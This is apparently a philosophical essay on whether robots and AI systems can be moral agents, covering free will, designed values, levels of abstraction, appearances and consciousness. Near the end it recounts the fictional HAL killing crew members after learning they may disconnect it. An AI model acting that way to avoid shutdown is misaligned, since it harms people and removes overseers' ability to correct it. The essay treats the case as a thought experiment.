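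It also seems to have causal control. It wouldn't have placed the order if it hadn't decided to buy, and it would still have placed it if it had made the same decision with a slower connection.

Bringsjord could object that List has made freedom depend on chance again. The 700 states may differ from the 300 only in the last digit of some price, which has nothing to do with the program's reasons. If that is all we mean by saying the program could have waited, it is no freer than PERI with a random number generator.

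List doesn't think free choices have to be unpredictable, however. He always orders a non-alcoholic drink in restaurants, and his friends can predict this, but he says the choice is still his. Suppose the forecast is so strong that the program buys from all 1,000 states. The description now allows only one outcome, so it's harder to see what the alternative is. List's remark about drinks suggests that waiting would still count as an option, because the program compared it with buying. This explanation doesn't rely on chance, but "it could have waited" then seems to mean little more than that it would have waited if it had judged waiting to be better. People who think free will is incompatible with determinism will say this isn't enough.

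A cruder program might buy whenever the average price over the last 50 days rises above the average over the last 200. List would not say that it has free will, because the rule explains its behaviour as well as talk of choice does. He excludes thermostats and chess computers for the same reason. He would presumably exclude PERI too, since "its program told it to drop the globe" already explains everything that "it chose to" would. He would then agree with Bringsjord that PERI isn't free, but his reason would be that PERI is so simple, not that its program is deterministic.

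Even the sophisticated trading program would not be morally responsible on List's view. He thinks great apes plausibly have free will, but that responsibility also requires a capacity for moral thought, which non-human animals largely lack. Free will in his sense therefore gives Sullins only one of the things a responsible robot would need.

### Do some AI agents already have free will?

Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, builds on Dennett and List but goes further, arguing that agents which combine a language model with memory, planning and the means to carry out their plans already have "functional free will". According to Neuroscience News, he examined Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, and "Spitenik", a fictional killer drone with the cognitive abilities of today's unmanned aircraft. The Debrief quotes him as saying that to understand and predict the latest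 agents, we need to assume that they have free will.

List sets out what it would take for an AI system to have free will, but doesn't try to settle whether any existing system has it. He avoids the term "functional free will" because it could suggest a lesser version of a physical kind of free will. In his view there is only one kind, and it belongs to agents, not to the physical systems that realise them.

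Two cases, one of them fictional, give little support to a claim about a whole generation of AI agents. Describing Voyager as making choices may well be a good way to predict its behavior, but to show that we *need* that description, we would have to compare it with explanations that mention only the game, the prompts and what the language model tends to produce.

If Voyager passes that test, it would choose how to pursue its goals, but we could still ask whether those goals are its own.

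### Values that someone else chose

Hakli and Mäkelä argue that a robot's goals are not its own in the way responsibility requires. They are willing to suppose that engineers could give a robot every capacity a moral agent needs, including consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values. The concession is shrewd because when critics say that robots lack some capacity, roboticists tend to reply that they can build it into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä think the robot might still not be responsible, because of how it acquired its values.

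They borrow an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann works on philosophy for twelve hours a day and loves it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented, but after years of reflection she values many other things more. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he secretly hires brainwashers, who replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it and approves of her new life when she thinks it over. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although they are now alike in every relevant psychological respect. If he is right, autonomy depends partly on an agent's past.

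Unlike Beth, a new robot has no values of its own for brainwashers to remove, but Mele's account also covers values that an agent has from the start. He calls a value compelled if the agent can't shed it, meaning she can't voluntarily bring about conditions that would let her get rid of it or greatly weaken it. If she didn't arrange this inability herself, the value isn't authentically hers.

Hakli and Mäkelä argue that learning doesn't solve the problem. The trading program might develop strategies that nobody foresaw, but it wouldn't learn anything unless someone had given it an objective, such as a reward to maximise. That objective guides everything the program learns, and the program seems unable to give it up.

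In reply to Sullins, they accept that outside influences may determine people's characters, but they say that what matters is the kind of determination, and that engineering is closer to brainwashing than to an ordinary upbringing. They made the case again in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019).

Hakli and Mäkelä also say the source of the compulsion needn't be an agent, which creates a problem. Many parents couldn't stop caring about their children if they tried. Evolution gave them this concern, and they had no part in it. By the same reasoning, a father who lies to get his daughter into a good school would be acting on a value that isn't his own, and we would have to excuse him. Hakli and Mäkelä could avoid this by saying that only values chosen by another agent are compelled, but they would then have to explain why it is worse to be shaped by an engineer than by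 natural selection.

### Why companies might be different

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, focuses on the designer's purpose. He distinguishes limiting what someone can do from controlling what they want. Suppose a man secretly blocks everything his neighbour might do except various ways of harming a third person. The neighbour may still be responsible for the one he picks, because it may be what he really wants to do. If the man instead manipulates him so that he can't conceive of doing anything else, the neighbour isn't responsible. Courtenage thinks design controls a machine in this second way, because people build machines to achieve some goal and can be sure of achieving it only if the design controls what the machine seeks.

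He doesn't think randomness would free the machine. Someone who rolls a die to make a decision has chosen to do so, whereas a machine uses random numbers because it was designed to. Being able to rewrite its own code wouldn't free it either, since it would judge every change by standards that came from the original design.

Companies also have founders who create them for a purpose, yet Courtenage thinks we are right to hold companies responsible. He says the difference is that nobody designed a company's members. A board whose members care about the environment can adopt environmental goals that the founders never thought of. He thinks manipulation excuses an agent only when it is total, and companies are only partly manipulated. The trading program's developers can change its objective, but they are not parts of the program, so their freedom doesn't make it free.

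Hakli and Mäkelä draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same fact. They think a group's members are ultimately responsible, because the group can act only through them and they keep control of their own actions. A robot is more independent than a company in this respect, because it can eventually act without continuous human control. Courtenage's example of the board fits Hakli and Mäkelä's view as well as it fits his, since we could credit the environmental goals to the people who proposed them.

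Courtenage also criticises List for relying on what we can observe, because covert manipulation may not show in behaviour, as with Beth, who now acts just like Ann. This is a fair objection to anyone who infers responsibility from present behaviour alone. However, List doesn't infer responsibility from free will, and the fact that engineers designed a robot isn't hidden.

Courtenage ultimately doesn't rule out free will in machines. He imagines a robot whose only instruction is to make people happy by being happy itself, and which has to learn how from the happy people it meets. He suggests that a design this general might leave the robot free enough to be responsible. He thinks there may be a threshold beyond which a designer's influence no longer excuses the machine, but he doesn't say how to find it.

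### Can anyone design a responsible agent?

Gudmunsen's doctoral thesis, *Artificial Moral Agency* (2023), compares designed machines with people in two thought experiments. In Mele's, a being called Diana knows everything about a deterministic universe. She assembles a human zygote atom by atom so that the man who grows from it, Ernie, will do exactly what she wants thirty years later. Ernie has excellent self-control and makes up his own mind by rational deliberation. In Derk Pereboom's, neuroscientists program a man called Plum at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly, and as a result he later decides to commit murder.

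Compatibilists disagree about these cases. Harry Frankfurt thinks responsibility depends only on what we are like now, not on how we became that way, so Ernie, Plum and even Beth can be responsible. Fischer thinks Plum isn't responsible if the neuroscientists take over his reasoning when he is already an adult, because the way he reaches his decision is not his own. But if they program him from the start, that way of deciding is his own, since he never had any other. On Fischer's view, engineers could presumably build a responsible robot, though they might undermine its responsibility by rewriting its values later.

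Gudmunsen doesn't think that Ernie or Plum is responsible, so he sympathises with Hakli and Mäkelä. But he thinks they have answered the wrong opponent, because they defend the idea that someone can be autonomous in a deterministic world, which Frankfurt and Fischer already accept. They need to identify some feature of a robot's history that rules out responsibility for robots but not for ordinary people.

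Gudmunsen's own definition of design may help. He says that someone designs an agent only if the purpose they give it explains a reasonable amount of what it does. A scientist who alters one gene to protect a child from cancer hasn't designed the child, because resistance to cancer explains very little of what the child later does. The trading program's purpose, by contrast, explains most of what it does. Gudmunsen concludes that designed systems generally aren't autonomous, but some kinds of design could produce agents that are. He thinks the most promising way to get artificial moral agents is to let them evolve.

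Courtenage's happy robot and Gudmunsen's gene-edited child both suggest that a designer's influence is a matter of degree. That seems more plausible than a rule that excludes everything anyone has designed. It also means we can't tell whether a care robot is responsible just by watching it with patients. We need to know how much of its behavior comes from a purpose its makers gave it.

### What Sullins can leave open

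Suppose Beth, absorbed in her new work, forgets to collect her young son from school. She has done something wrong, even if we blame the dean. If a moral agent is just something whose conduct can be right or wrong, then Beth is a moral agent, and a robot could be one too, whatever we decide about its history. Sullins can leave free will open to this extent. Deborah Johnson would still object, because she thinks intending arises from freedom.

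Sullins can't leave free will open when it comes to blame. He says that programmers are only "somewhat responsible" for what an autonomous robot does, and that robots which pass his tests will have responsibilities of their own. If a robot carer with all of Ann's capacities deliberately neglects a patient, Frankfurt's view allows us to blame the robot, while Hakli and Mäkelä would excuse it. Sullins has to choose between these views, and his remark that humans are programmed too doesn't help him do so, because both sides can accept it.

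He can still leave open whether determinism is true and whether anyone has robust free will. But he wants the robot carer and the nurse to be comparably free when they work together, so he needs another notion of freedom for the comparison. List's capacity for choice would work. List denies that this notion is watered down, because it is what judges look for in a defendant. An incompatibilist will say that it replaces free will with something weaker. Either way, the robot needs this capacity, and PERI apparently doesn't have it.

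## Does machine agency depend on who is describing the machine?

Sullins calls the robots of his day moral agents of a sort, but only at certain levels of abstraction. He took the idea of a level from Floridi and Sanders (2004). Their paper, *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argues that whether something is an agent always depends on the level at which we describe it. If they are right, a machine's agency may seem to depend on who is describing it rather than on the machine alone, much as whether something is on the left depends on where the speaker is standing.

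A level of abstraction is a set of observables, which are features someone has chosen to record, each with a range of possible values. Floridi and Sanders imagine overhearing a collector, an amateur mechanic and an economist discussing something. The collector says it has had only one owner, the mechanic says its engine isn't the original, and the economist says spare parts are expensive. They are probably all talking about the same car, but each describes it at a different level. A buyer who wanted to know everything the collector and the mechanic knew would use a lower, more detailed level that included both of theirs.

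At a given level, a system's state is the set of values its observables have at one moment, and a transition is a change from one state to another. Some transitions involve input from the surroundings or output to them, while others are internal. Whether a transition is internal can depend on the level. If we record a car's speed but not the position of its accelerator, the car seems to speed up by itself. If we record the accelerator too, we see the car responding to the driver's foot.

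If we record only whether something affects its surroundings, a person is no different from an earthquake. Floridi and Sanders therefore say that a system is an agent at a given level only if it meets three criteria there:

- Interactivity: the system and its surroundings can act on each other.
- Autonomy: the system can change its state without directly responding to something outside it.
- Adaptability: the system's interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

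This is a very thin notion of autonomy. The car has it for as long as nobody records the accelerator.

### Matchboxes that learn noughts and crosses

Floridi and Sanders illustrate the criteria with Menace, a matchbox machine that Donald Michie described in 1961. It has about 300 boxes, one for each position it can face in noughts and crosses. Each box contains beads, and each colour of bead stands for a different move. On Menace's turn, an operator finds the box for the current position and picks a bead at random. If Menace loses, she discards the beads she picked. If it ties, she returns each bead to its box with another of the same colour, and if it wins, she returns each bead with three more.

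Suppose the box for the empty board starts with four beads each for the centre, a corner and an edge, so Menace has a one in three chance of opening in a corner. It opens on an edge and loses, which removes one edge bead and leaves 11 beads. In the next game it opens in a corner and wins, which adds three corner beads. Seven of the 14 beads are now for a corner, so its chance of opening there has risen to a half. After enough games, Menace never loses.

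Someone who watches a single game sees Menace respond to its opponent and make moves that the position doesn't determine, but can't see it learn. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees its play improve and concludes that it has changed its rule for choosing moves. Someone who can also see the beads and the operator's manual finds that the rule has stayed the same throughout: draw a bead at random, then add or remove beads according to the result. At that level of description, the number of beads is part of Menace's state, so learning is only a change of state.

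| What the observer records | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The moves in one game | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The moves and results of many games | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Many games, the beads and the manual | Yes | Yes | No | No |

### Morality without minds

Floridi and Sanders count an agent as a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. They imagine two carers in a hospital, H and W, who both gather information about a patient, make their own decisions and learn from earlier treatments. H kills the patient, whereas W cures her. One is a human and the other is a machine. If we record only the abilities they share, we can't tell which one is the machine, so Floridi and Sanders conclude that both are moral agents. They call this approach "mind-less morality".

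They set a threshold to decide whether an agent is good or evil. For an email filter, the threshold might be sorting 2% of messages wrongly. A filter with a 1.5% error rate is then morally good, and one with a 3% error rate is evil. For a thermostat that responds to how hospital patients are feeling, we could measure the gap between the patients' actual and desired well-being.

People have to set the tolerance, as Floridi and Sanders accept. People also have to choose what to measure, which can matter just as much. A filter that misplaces one message in 1,000 easily passes the 2% test, even if that message is always an urgent one from a hospital.

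One objection is that a moral agent must intend its actions. Floridi and Sanders reply that we cannot reliably know an agent's intentions, so we should rely on what we have agreed to observe. Their reply has the same weakness as Sullins's argument from other minds, since moral agency may require intentions even if they are hard to check.

They also reply, using Floridi's distinction between accountability and responsibility, that an agent needs intentions to be responsible but not to be accountable. A rescue dog that finds a buried climber is the source of something good, even though the search is a game to the dog. They agree that it would be ridiculous to blame software. When a program does harm, they suggest monitoring and modifying it, disconnecting it or deleting it, much as antivirus software repairs, quarantines or deletes an infected file.

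This second reply is better, but it can't help Sullins much, because he thinks robots that pass his tests will have responsibilities of their own. Floridi and Sanders make a weaker claim, so they can leave intentions out.

### Different levels, different answers

Critics can say that agency on these accounts belongs to the observer rather than the machine, because the observer chooses the level, may know less than the designer, and may be judging by an appearance the manufacturer created for her.

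Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that some choice of this kind is unavoidable. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, and they approach the question through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. They start from a common definition of an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. We can't check any of these without first making a choice:

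- Boundary: when a person uses a stick, we can count the stick as part of the agent or as part of the surroundings.
- Source of action: whether a causal model contains an agent can depend on which variables we put into it.
- Goals: even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, so we need some principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
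- Adaptation: if a program gives a fixed response to each input, we can call it adaptive because its output changes with its input, or not adaptive because the same input always gets the same output.

Abel and colleagues call a set of such choices a reference frame. They don't formally prove that agency depends on one, and they leave open how to choose one. They mention, as one possible rule, Dennett's idea that we should treat something as an agent when doing so is useful.

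*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then be a property of a perspective, not an objective feature of a system. It proposes examining how a system's parts process information instead, and attributing agency only to systems capable of the highest of three classes of processing.

The objection is hasty, because something can be relative and still objective. A seated train passenger is at rest relative to the train and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and neither speed is a matter of opinion. Similarly, anyone who records enough of Menace's games will find that its play improves, which is consistent with the fixed rule that anyone who records the beads will find.

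Observers on a train and beside the track disagree about the train's speed, but they agree about whether it hits another train. We can usually manage with several speeds, whereas a hospital that has to decide whether to treat its care robot as a moral agent needs one answer. So if moral agency is to settle what people should do, it has to be more like the collision than the speed.

Floridi answers that we can rank levels by how informative, coherent, elegant and explanatory they are, and by how well they fit the data. He therefore accepts many levels but does not accept that they are all equally good. Some are clearly bad. For example, if we recorded only the colour of Menace's matchboxes, we would learn nothing about how it plays.

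The ranking is less clear when two levels are both good. The level that includes the beads is more informative, since it gives the exact odds of every move. The tournament level is simpler, and "it learns from its mistakes" is most of what a new opponent needs to know. Someone who wants to repair Menace should prefer the level with the beads. Ranking helps once we know what we want a description for, but it doesn't determine which purpose matters when we ask whether something is a moral agent. It can also be unclear what belongs in a level, and *On Floridi's Method of Levels of Abstraction* (2014) discusses how we should specify one.

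Floridi and Sanders also require that the right level count humans as moral agents. This gives them a good reply to anyone who dismisses Menace because its rule never changes. If we could record every connection in a person's brain, and the laws by which those connections change, her learning might also look like a change of state under fixed rules. She would then fail the test of adaptability, so we can't exclude a machine on these grounds unless we also exclude people.

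However, humans are also moral agents at a level of description that includes intentions. The constraint therefore doesn't settle whether Floridi and Sanders are right to leave intentions out or Deborah Johnson is right to think they are essential.

### What the user can't see

*Agency in Physics* (2020) gives a reason to suspect that agency is only a gap in our descriptions. Physicists often say that an agent compresses a gas by pushing a piston. They don't ask what made the agent push, and the agent could even be the wind, compressing a mass of air by driving it down a mountain. On this view, an agent is any system with physical links that our account ignores. A care robot would therefore stop being an agent once someone traced the causes of its behaviour.

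Floridi and Sanders's account of software seems to make machine agency depend on who is describing the machine. When users could read a program's code, it made sense to describe the program at a level that included the code. The users of most modern software can't see the code, so Floridi and Sanders think a level that leaves it out is appropriate. At that level, a filter that learns its user's preferences is an agent. It seems to follow that a company could stop its filter from being an agent by publishing the code. Sullins's intention test has the same awkward consequence.

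Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, develop the objection by comparing the user's level with the designer's. They consider artificial agents controlled by tables, which may be unmodifiable, modifiable or fully modifiable. Suppose a care robot's table specifies what it does in each situation, and the robot can't change any entry. The patient may see a carer who makes her own decisions, but the designer sees a machine that follows the table. Grodzinsky and colleagues conclude that such a robot isn't a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does.

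This is convincing for a machine like Block's lookup robot. Its table could prescribe gentler handling after a scolding, and the patient would think the robot had learned. The designer knows that the patient's explanation is wrong, so she isn't just describing the robot at another level.

Grodzinsky and colleagues argue that a robot's designer would still have strong moral responsibility even if the robot could modify its whole table, had machine versions of learning and intentionality, and met all of Floridi and Sanders's conditions.

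Menace shows why this is plausible. Its boxes are a kind of modifiable table, but Michie decided how game results should modify it. If he had told operators to add beads after a loss and remove them after a win, the same boxes would have learned to lose. Courtenage made a similar point about machines that rewrite their own code.

But the designer's responsibility doesn't show that the robot isn't a moral agent. If a surgeon hands an operation over to a trainee she knows to be careless, both are responsible for the mistakes that follow, and her responsibility doesn't reduce the trainee's. Floridi and Sanders could also accept everything Grodzinsky and colleagues say about the designer of the fully modifiable robot, since they never claimed that the robot was responsible.

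Dennett has a different reply to the suspicion that we see agency in a machine only because we don't know how it works. He thinks the patterns we describe as beliefs and desires are there whether or not anyone notices them. Menace's improvement would appear in a record of its games even if nobody read it. Michie knew how the beads worked and could see the improvement as well as any opponent, so we can know how a machine works and still see that it learns.

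This reply defends the idea that a machine can show real patterns at a level of description that leaves out its mechanism. It doesn't defend Sullins's intention test as he words it, because the test depends on what observers are forced to say rather than on which patterns exist.

### Faces that manufacturers choose

Suppose a company sells its care robot in two versions that run the same program. One is a plain cabinet on wheels. The other has a face, and when a patient complains, its face falls and it apologises in a soft voice. Many families would probably say the second robot felt guilty and had meant to do better, but few would say this of the cabinet. If appearances are enough for moral agency, the company can make a robot a moral agent by changing how it looks and sounds.

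Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, thinks moral practice depends on appearance, even though he knows designers can give robots whatever "mask" they want. We hold people responsible all the time without first finding out what is in their minds. Even a court, he argues, can only reconstruct a crime from how the accused and the events appear. He compares this to watching a play, where a good actor only has to appear to have the character's desires and beliefs.

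Coeckelbergh therefore proposes that we ascribe "virtual" moral agency and responsibility to a machine to the extent that it appears to have the capacities of a responsible human. We can do this without taking a position on what goes on inside it. Virtual responsibility would call only for virtual blame, so it would be enough for a robot to look unhappy when scolded. He doubts that punishing robots in this way would do any good, and he worries that it would make society less humane.

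To meet his standard, a robot would have to seem free, rational and aware of itself, and ideally show moral sensitivity and imagination. In 2009 he thought that all existing artificial agents would probably fail to meet it, and that people should blame the users and designers when something went wrong.

Coeckelbergh is right that we normally deal with one another on the basis of appearances, but we also correct our first impressions. A jury moved by a defendant's tears will think again when it hears that he practised them. Coeckelbergh allows for this, since he says some perceptions and reconstructions are more adequate than others. He can say the jury is using one appearance to correct another.

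If so, Coeckelbergh should let people use the robot's records to correct the impression its face gives. Suppose the engineers show the family that a complaint makes the robot lower its eyebrows and apologise, but changes nothing else. The robot will no longer appear guilty to anyone who has understood this. Coeckelbergh can accept that result, but he then has to let people look inside the robot, and his approach loses the advantage of not requiring them to.

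Dennett's claim about real patterns doesn't solve the problem on its own, because the robot's apologies are a real pattern too. But it does suggest looking for a wider pattern. A nurse who feels guilty about giving the wrong pill will apologise, check the next dose twice and perhaps warn her colleagues. If the robot only apologises, calling it guilty helps us predict very little of what it does next. The company could imitate the wider pattern, but it would then have to build a robot that really was more careful after a mistake.

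Torrance (2013), in *Artificial Consciousness and Artificial Ethics*, objects to Coeckelbergh's general approach. He imagines a robot gardener whose owner treats it harshly whenever its work isn't good enough, and which then behaves as though it were in distress. Is it really in distress, and is the owner doing something wrong? Torrance contrasts two views:

- Social-relationism, which he attributes to Coeckelbergh and the philosopher David Gunkel, says that these questions have no correct answer beyond the attitudes that a society comes to adopt.
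- Realism, which Torrance defends, says that a whole society could get the answers wrong.

He compares the robot's distress to life on a distant planet. Astrobiologists may disagree about what counts as good evidence of life there, but their disagreement doesn't affect whether life exists. If people wrongly decide that robots suffer, they may spend resources on machines that need nothing while humans go without, but they may cause suffering on an enormous scale if they wrongly decide that robots don't suffer.

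Coeckelbergh's 2009 paper argues that we can't be sure of the facts about what goes on inside a robot and needn't wait for them, but it doesn't deny that there are such facts. Torrance's examples are still a problem for this more modest view, because agnosticism can do harm when mistakes in either direction would be so serious.

Torrance writes mainly about who can be wronged, which he thinks depends largely on who can have good and bad experiences. But he adds that we can make similar mistakes about moral agency. Giving machines too much of the responsibility for harm may hide what their designers, buyers and users did, while giving them too little may lead us to blame people unfairly and deny machines credit they deserve. The robot with the sad face makes the first mistake more likely, because a family that is forgiving the robot may not ask why the company sold a machine that mixes up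 pills.

A realist also needs a way to find out the facts. Torrance proposes eleven conditions for judging whether a machine is conscious, ranging from having a brain-like structure and something like a metabolism to interacting fluently with people and answering searching questions about its own experience. He admits that the list is a draft and that people will disagree about how to weight the conditions. Even an agreed list wouldn't settle whether a care robot was a moral agent, unless moral agents have to be conscious.

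### Choosing a standard and meeting it

Moral agency might involve both choice and fact, as a height limit on a roller coaster does. The operators can set the limit at 1.4 metres or some other height, but how tall a child is doesn't depend on them. Similarly, people have to decide which features matter for moral agency, and Abel and colleagues may be right that they can't settle this by measurement. Whether a particular robot has those features is still a fact about the robot.

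The choice needn't be arbitrary either. The operators presumably chose 1.4 metres because the safety bar doesn't hold smaller children. If we want to know which program to repair or disconnect, it makes sense to record whether it interacts, acts independently and learns, as Floridi and Sanders do. If we want to know who deserves blame, we need to record more, because a person who harms a patient by accident deserves less blame than one who meant to. So we can accept Floridi and Sanders's levels for finding the source of a harm and still reject them for deciding who is responsible.

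Sullins's intention test makes agency depend on the observer in a more troublesome way, because a machine passes if it seems to the observer to have intentions. The result can then depend on how well the observer judges and on features that make the machine look more intentional than it is. Sullins could avoid this by following List and treating the family's impression of the care robot only as evidence of agency, which the engineers could overrule.

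## Does this standard make moral agency too easy to have?

People who say that Sullins makes moral agency too easy to have may have different objections. They may think that too many things qualify, so that we would have to call a robot vacuum or an email filter a moral agent. They may accept that only impressive machines qualify, but object that the word "moral" no longer means much if a machine can qualify without understanding that anything is right or wrong. Or they may worry that a machine's makers will escape blame for what it does.

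A standard for moral agency might let too many things qualify, or it might let people shift blame onto machines, and it can have either problem without the other. If only one robot in the world ever passed Sullins's tests, nobody could say that too many things qualified, but its manufacturer might still blame the robot for an accident. A huge number of programs qualify under Floridi and Sanders's criteria, but Floridi and Sanders think it would be ridiculous to blame software, so calling a filter a moral agent needn't excuse its programmers.

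### Johnson's five conditions

Johnson, in *Computer systems*, takes five conditions from contemporary action theory. Behaviour counts as an action, and so as something we can judge morally, only if it meets all of them:

1. The agent has internal mental states, such as beliefs and desires, and one of these is an intending to act.
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
3. The internal states cause the outward behaviour.
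4. The behaviour has an effect.
5. The effect is on a patient, whom it can help or harm.

Johnson thinks computers can meet the last four conditions. If a hospital computer sends a signal that turns off a life-support machine, its internal states cause the signal, and the signal harms someone. Only the condition about mental states keeps the computer from being a moral agent.

Johnson puts particular weight on the intending to act. Suppose John and Jack both believe that Mary is about to do something terrible, both want to stop her, and both have a gun within reach. John shoots her and Jack doesn't. Their beliefs and desires are the same, so she says the difference is that John freely formed an intending to act. She thinks computers have no such intendings.

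One could reply that some computers behave unpredictably and may be free too. Johnson answers that we can't know whether their unpredictability resembles ours in the way that matters morally, which she admits is mysterious. But then we can't know that it doesn't, so her premise supports only doubt about whether computers can be moral agents on their own, and not her conclusion that they "can never be".

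Johnson's argument against "as if" descriptions is a stronger objection to Sullins. She says we can talk as if a computer's states were mental, but doing so stretches the word "mental" and blurs what moral agency is. People who call computers moral agents are claiming that a new kind of moral being exists, not just a good model of one. She understands the temptation, because computers act on the world as well as represent it. Unlike a simulated storm, which gets nobody wet, a robot that simulates a nurse gives real pills to patients. But this shows only that what the robot does matters morally, which Johnson already accepts.

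### Landmines, worms and their makers

Johnson calls computers "moral entities" to distinguish them from both moral agents and natural objects. Designers build a computer to respond to input in certain ways and users put it to work, so she thinks we should evaluate the designer, the machine and the user together. Brey (2014) similarly gives artefacts a role in moral situations without treating them as moral agents.

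Johnson's simplest example is a landmine that kills a child years after a battle. She thinks it would be a mistake to say that the landmine acted autonomously, even though nobody was controlling it and the soldiers who laid it never meant to kill that child. Its designers made it explode under pressure from anything, and the soldiers chose where to put it. Describing the landmine as independent of them makes it seem like a natural hazard.

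Johnson then considers a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and infects them with a worm. It learns which techniques work best, until neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it gets in. She thinks this makes no difference, because the program learns the way its designer programmed it to. If the designer and user can't foresee what it will do, they are taking a risk by releasing it.

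Johnson developed her criticism of artificial moral agents with Keith Miller. Their paper *Un-making artificial moral agents* (2008) starts from Floridi and Sanders's paper. According to Powers (2013), in *On the Moral Agency of Computers*, they object to "untethering" computers from their designers and from the social conditions in which people make and use them.

But we do sometimes separate what a machine did from what its designer did. Dennett (1996), in *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, discusses the game in which IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue took a stray pawn while Kasparov was attacking its king, a move that Dennett says Deep Blue's principal designer, Feng-hsiung Hsu, would never have dared to consider. He credits Deep Blue with the win, and would congratulate Hsu as we might congratulate Kasparov's teachers.

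We can credit a machine with what it does and still blame its makers for any harm it causes. Suppose a chess robot's arm struck a spectator. "I didn't do it, the robot did" would be a poor excuse, because designers have a duty to make their machines safe, whereas Hsu had no duty to find the best move himself.

### Does a moral agent have to feel anything?

The philosopher Kenneth Einar Himma says that a moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely and must know right from wrong. If someone injects a man with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry, the man doesn't freely choose what he does next. A woman with a severe psychosis may not understand that her actions are wrong. Knowing right from wrong requires moral concepts, a grasp of basic principles, and the ability to see when a principle applies. Himma thinks dogs act but can't deliberate about reasons.

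Neither condition mentions consciousness, but Himma finds it reasonable to think that both presuppose it. Moral agents are accountable for what they do, and he thinks it is irrational to praise or punish something that can't feel pride or shame.

This may confuse what makes someone guilty with what makes it worthwhile to scold him. Dennett points out that the law doesn't require a murderer to be capable of feeling guilt or remorse, so Mr Spock, the unemotional officer in *Star Trek*, could commit murder. Spock is presumably conscious, so the example doesn't refute Himma's conclusion, but it suggests that an agent can be guilty without being able to feel ashamed.

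A different argument, in Véliz's *Moral zombies* (2021), is that something without feelings can't value anything, and so can't act for moral reasons. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary physical duplicate of a human being that has no experiences. Moral zombies would give to charity and betray their friends as we do, but they would never feel guilt or sympathy. Véliz thinks algorithms are a little like this, since they feel nothing but already help decide whom a company hires or a court sends to jail.

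Véliz's example is a robot that sees someone struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it. According to Véliz, the robot is following an instruction, and the person's aching arms aren't a reason for it, since it has no idea what aching arms feel like and no desire to relieve them. She adds that we can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons. That is harder to believe now that so many people have typed an objection to a chatbot and seen it change its answer, though she could reply that the chatbot still doesn't care about the reasons.

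Véliz uses a four-level scale proposed by the philosopher James Moor. Machines at the first level merely have ethical consequences, and those at the second, such as cash machines, are designed with ethics in mind. Machines at the third level can identify ethical problems and work out what to do, and those at the fourth also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Véliz denies that anything could reach the third level without reaching the fourth. Sullins's robot carer would have to do so, because it is supposed to deal with moral problems and may have no consciousness.

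### Understanding pain without feeling it

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, imagines a team that can give a robot any capacity except consciousness. She argues that the robot could still have four capacities that stricter accounts of moral agency require:

- Action: the robot needs beliefs, desires and intentions, but these needn't feel like anything. Thea can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without any particular feeling of wanting it.
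- Moral concepts: it could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do.
- Responsiveness to moral reasons: it could notice that a short cut would injure a bystander, count this against the short cut, and go the long way round.
- Moral understanding: it could explain in its own words why something is wrong and apply the explanation to a similar case.

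A care robot with these capacities might refuse to lower a patient into scalding water, explain why, and work out for itself that it should also let the patient's soup cool.

Véliz accepts that we needn't have felt every kind of pain to understand other people's, but she thinks we need some sense of what pleasure and pain are like. Semler doubts that our own experience helps that much. Ordinary sadness doesn't teach someone what depression is like. Nobody can imagine how an octopus suffers, yet we understand that it is wrong to make one suffer.

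Semler admits that the people in these examples have all felt something. Someone who has never seen one particular shade of blue can imagine it from the shades on either side, but someone who has never seen any colour has nothing to start from. Véliz can say the same about pain, but she would still have to explain why the missing experience matters for moral agency, since a driver who sees only in black and white can know which traffic light means stop and is at fault if he drives through it.

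Semler also considers whether a robot without feelings would have any motive to be good. She replies that it could want others to be well off, and that it might have fewer selfish desires than we do, since it would get no pleasure from satisfying them.

Gudmunsen also concludes that moral agency doesn't require consciousness. He argues that we competently judge whether non-humans are moral agents without knowing whether they are conscious. We can confidently deny that wasps are moral agents without knowing whether they feel anything, but that is because they so clearly can't think about right and wrong. It doesn't follow that something that could think about right and wrong would be a moral agent without being conscious. Semler's argument is better because she considers that case directly.

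Semler's account only partly supports Sullins. It excludes toddlers, animals, cash machines and simple chatbots from moral agency. She calls criteria like his "highly revisionary" and says that anyone who leaves out the capacities on her list must justify doing so. If she is right, Sullins's robots would need some understanding to be moral agents, though they wouldn't need to feel anything.

### HAL and the guilty mind

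In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, a spaceship's computer called HAL kills members of the crew after finding out that they may disconnect it. Dennett asks whether this is murder. In English and American law, a murderer must have a guilty mind, or *mens rea*. When a malfunctioning robot arm crushed a repairman in a Japanese factory in 1981, the death was an industrial accident, because the arm had no purposes or beliefs that could make it guilty.

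Dennett thinks Deep Blue has "skeletal" beliefs and desires that aren't quite enough for guilt. It is hard to see what is missing if we look only at the chessboard, where the program can't even cheat. A human grandmaster might lose a game on purpose to save a life or keep a promise, and we might blame her if she didn't. To face such a choice, Deep Blue would have to perceive the wider world, divide its time among many projects, and watch its own thinking for bad habits and dead ends. It would then have beliefs about its beliefs and desires about its desires, which Dennett calls higher-order intentionality and considers necessary for moral responsibility.

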